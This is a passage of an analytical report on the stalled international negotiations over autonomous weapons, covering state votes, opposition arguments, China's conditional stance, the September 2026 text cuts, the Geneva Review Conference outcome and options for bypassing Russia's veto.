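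Argentina also voted yes and explained its vote at the same meeting. It had joined other countries in proposing a legally binding protocol to the CCW, with prohibitions and regulations, and it wanted the resolution to give the discussions new impetus. The United States and Argentina thus voted the same way despite disagreeing about whether to start negotiating a treaty. Their later votes do not clearly reflect that disagreement either. By December 2025 the United States was voting no and Argentina was abstaining. In that session Argentina also joined Israel and the United States in opposing a resolution on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East, so its abstention may reflect a broader shift in its diplomacy.

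Russia, by contrast, voted no in 2023 and said that it opposed any binding instrument. Its position has been clear from its votes since then. Yes votes are harder to interpret because they have come from declared supporters of a treaty, governments that have never stated a view and, until 2025, the United States.

In October 2026, 163 states voted yes, while the campaign's monitor counted 130 that had ever declared support for a binding instrument. At least 33 of the yes votes therefore came from states that had not declared such support. The true number is probably higher, because some of the 130 were likely among the 16 members that did not vote.

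## Which states hold out, and why has the majority not been enough?

In January 2026, Automated Decision Research listed twelve states as opponents of a legally binding instrument: Australia, Belarus, Estonia, India, Israel, Japan, North Korea, Poland, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States (Fleck, 2026). The title of Fleck's article, *Twelve Countries Say No to Banning Autonomous Weapons*, refers to a ban, but the list covers opposition to binding rules of any kind, so the twelve had not accepted even a two-tier treaty.

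A state can oppose a treaty without voting against the UN resolutions. The table compares the list with the First Committee vote of 29 October 2026 and with reports from the Geneva conference three weeks later. Løvold named only the states that voted no, so the others may have voted yes, abstained or missed the vote.

| State | Vote in October 2026 | Reported position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
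| Russia | No | Refused a mandate to "negotiate" |
| United States | No | Proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines |
| Israel | No | Resisted binding rules |
| Belarus, North Korea | No | No individual report |
| Japan, South Korea, United Kingdom | Yes, abstained or absent | Resisted binding rules |
| Australia, Estonia, India, Poland | Yes, abstained or absent | No individual report |

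Five of the twelve states on the list cast the only no votes. The other seven had little reason to vote no, since the draft left open what form the instrument would take.

The list also understates the resistance. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that two EU diplomats told Politico that Türkiye opposed binding rules in November. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany backed an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Four weeks earlier, both countries had joined 50 states in calling for a strict negotiating mandate, according to a Guardian article summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026).

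Reports from the conference do not show any of the twelve changing sides. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), the Guardian described European and NATO states as supporting a new protocol or willing to accept one. Those states could include Estonia and Poland, but Bot Mutiny's summary does not name them.

### The case against a treaty

The most common objection is that existing humanitarian law is enough. It already requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. In 2015 the British Foreign Office gave this reason for opposing a ban, and Russia and Israel have made similar arguments in Geneva. The United States largely favours leaving each state to impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law, according to Bot Mutiny.

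Supporters reply that the law assumes a human decision-maker. Commanders must answer for unlawful attacks, but responsibility is much harder to assign when software has made much of the decision, as Gerald Mako argues in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). He adds that governments mostly review the legality of their own new weapons and disclose little about how they do it. Blinding lasers are also a useful precedent for a specific rule, because states banned them even though humanitarian law already prohibited unnecessary suffering.

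India has argued that negotiations are premature while states disagree about what the weapons are. In August 2026, Stop Killer Robots answered this kind of objection by saying that states should reach further agreement through negotiations, not before them. The objection weakened in September, when the Geneva experts adopted a report that included a characterisation of the weapons. India did not block the report, although it could have as a CCW party.

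Other opponents say the weapons could save lives. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva experts, the United States described munitions that disable themselves and software that helps commanders locate civilians. Russia argued in 2019 that autonomous weapons could avoid errors caused by an operator's mental or physical state, and Israel has also cited military and humanitarian advantages. But a two-tier treaty would leave many such uses legal. Russia and the United States also pressed for the September cuts, which removed predictability and reliability from the experts' text, and this is hard to reconcile with a claim that the weapons will be more dependable than people.

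Military interest probably explains more of the opposition than any of these arguments. Human Rights Watch found in 2020 that China, Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States were investing heavily in autonomous weapons, and Australia and Türkiye were investing too. Six of those eight are on the list of twelve, and Türkiye resisted binding rules in November. The Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command a month before the conference. Estonia and Poland may have a different motive, since both border Russia and could want such weapons for their own defence.

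### China's conditional support

China is not on the list because it says it supports a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", a position it repeated in the First Committee in October 2025. In 2018 it called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, but not on their development.

China's definition limits this support further. According to the Lieber Institute, a Chinese working paper of 2022 proposed to prohibit only systems that have all five of these traits:

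- The system is lethal.
- It is fully autonomous, with no possibility of human intervention.
- Nobody can terminate its operation.
- Its effects are indiscriminate.
- It evolves in ways that nobody controls.

China's proposed ban would not cover a drone that chose its own human targets if an operator could call off the attack. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so the ban would outlaw almost nothing that is legal now. Mako calls China's position comfortable and low-risk because the country can advocate human control while its armed forces keep most of the systems they are developing.

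The Guardian listed China among the states that supported or would accept a new protocol in November 2026. China did not have to show how much it would agree to, because Russia was already blocking the mandate.

### The cuts of September 2026

The Geneva experts finished their three-year mandate early on 5 September. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) cites a Washington Post report that Russian and American representatives had removed several safeguards from the draft. The Post based its report on documents and three people familiar with the talks.

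With the references to design and development cut, the text covers less of how armies and companies build the weapons. It now refers only to humanitarian law, so it does not cover police or border guards who use such weapons outside armed conflict, where human rights law governs the use of force. Human Rights Watch reported that the experts also dropped explainability and traceability, which investigators would need to find out why a system attacked a particular target.

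The report still says that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. Russia and the United States accepted both points. Treaty supporters had to accept the cuts in return or go to the November conference without an agreed text.

### The Review Conference

Governments arrived in Geneva with three competing plans:

- **One year:** Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol that same year.
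- **Two years:** Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the responsible committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028, also leading to a draft protocol.
- **Five years:** the United States proposed further talks on optional guidelines.

Russia first raised a procedural objection. The European Union, which attends CCW meetings as an observer, had often used its speaking time to condemn the invasion of Ukraine. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Russia wanted observers to speak only at the end of the day and any party to be able to stop them if they became "politicised". Ireland called this a prospective veto over what observers could say, and the United States and the United Kingdom also objected. Two smaller CCW meetings the week before had already ended without adopting their agendas.

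On 16 November, Russia blocked the Review Conference's agenda too (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). Delegates got round the veto by meeting informally all week, but observers were excluded. On the last day, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair over the exclusion of non-member countries. Russia's complaint about the EU had some sympathisers. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, said that many delegations considered the EU hypocritical for condemning the war in Ukraine while saying little about Gaza.

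Schialer's plan had the support of a clear majority early in the week, and about a dozen states favoured the one-year deadline. The text then became weaker in stages, which Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, recorded:

| Time | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" |
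| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering, while the American delegates wanted a text everyone could accept. The United States still got much of what it wanted, because the final text does not commit it to binding rules.

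The majority made most of the concessions. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that treaty supporters softened their position in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The experts' mandate was about to expire, so refusing a weak text could have ended the Geneva talks. Supporters worried about that more than Russia did, which gave Russia more leverage than the consensus rule alone gave it.

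### Progress or failure?

The mandate requires the experts to report in 2028 and leaves the legal form of the instrument open. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called it "a significant step forward" for humanitarian disarmament in a statement (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Thöni said that all 128 parties had agreed to start drafting (The Brussels Times, *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could be half full or half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

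This reading has some merit. Since 2023 the experts had been working on "a set of elements of an instrument", and now they are to draft the instrument itself. Nothing in the mandate prevents it from becoming a binding protocol.

Critics focus on the veto. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Max Tegmark called the result "an empty agreement" that would prolong discussions for years. Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, which promotes international law, called the decision "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had said that states should reject any mandate without a specified outcome.

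The critics have the better argument. Russia or the United States can still block a protocol in 2028, and neither has made any concession that makes this less likely. The more optimistic reading depends on one of them changing its policy, or on the other parties using the draft in another forum.

### Ways round the veto

Under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of parties can bring about a negotiating conference without consensus. That requires 65 parties, and 70 have called the experts' text ready for negotiation. If six of those declined to support a conference, supporters would need to replace them with other parties. France and Germany are among the 70, and neither was insisting on a binding protocol in November.

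Even a successful request for a conference under Article 8 might not remove the veto. The conference must adopt a protocol "in the same manner as this Convention", which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents could attend and argue that consensus is still required, so the article is more useful for opening negotiations than for concluding them.

The General Assembly could open negotiations by majority vote and set rules that allow voting on the final text. In 2013, the Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote a few days after Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on it at a UN conference. In 2017, a conference convened by the Assembly adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, although no nuclear-armed state took part. States outside the CCW could also participate fully, and Human Rights Watch has recommended the Assembly as the more inclusive forum.

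Not all of the 163 states that voted yes in October 2026 would support such a move. They had asked the CCW to advance to negotiations, and some may have voted yes because the resolution kept the matter in Geneva.

A group of willing states could also negotiate outside the UN. Canada led such a process for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines, and Norway led another for the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, both after CCW members had failed to agree on a ban. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. Grete Herlofson, head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway to prepare a parallel process before the Review Conference had begun. Rauf expects the decision to depend on what the Geneva talks produce by 2028 and on whether treaty supporters are willing to leave them.

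By early December 2026, no government had publicly taken on leading treaty negotiations outside the UN, as Canada did for landmines and Norway did for cluster munitions. Many supporters want the military powers to take part in negotiations and may prefer to wait for 2028, even if the chance of success is small.

### A treaty without the main military powers

Any treaty made outside the CCW would probably lack Russia, the United States and Israel, though they could also decline to join a CCW protocol. Because the CCW works by consensus, the military powers would help write the protocol and might therefore accept it. But consensus also lets them remove whatever they dislike, as they did in September.

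The landmine and cluster munitions treaties give mixed evidence on whether a treaty can restrain states that refuse to join. The United States never joined the landmine treaty, yet it hardly used anti-personnel mines in the following quarter-century. A treaty can make a weapon harder to defend in public and discourage allies and suppliers from helping those who use it. But Russia has used both kinds of weapon extensively in Ukraine, and the United States has supplied Ukraine with both. Estonia and Poland, two of the twelve opponents of an autonomous weapons treaty, have left the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

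Autonomous weapons would be harder to police than landmines. Inspectors can identify a landmine by looking at it, but the same drone may need human approval for one strike and not the next, depending on its software. Many members of a treaty would also have no such weapons to give up, so the main benefits would come from members that build or buy them, and from military cooperation between members and non-members. NATO states that joined, for example, would have to decide whether their forces could take part in American operations that used prohibited systems.
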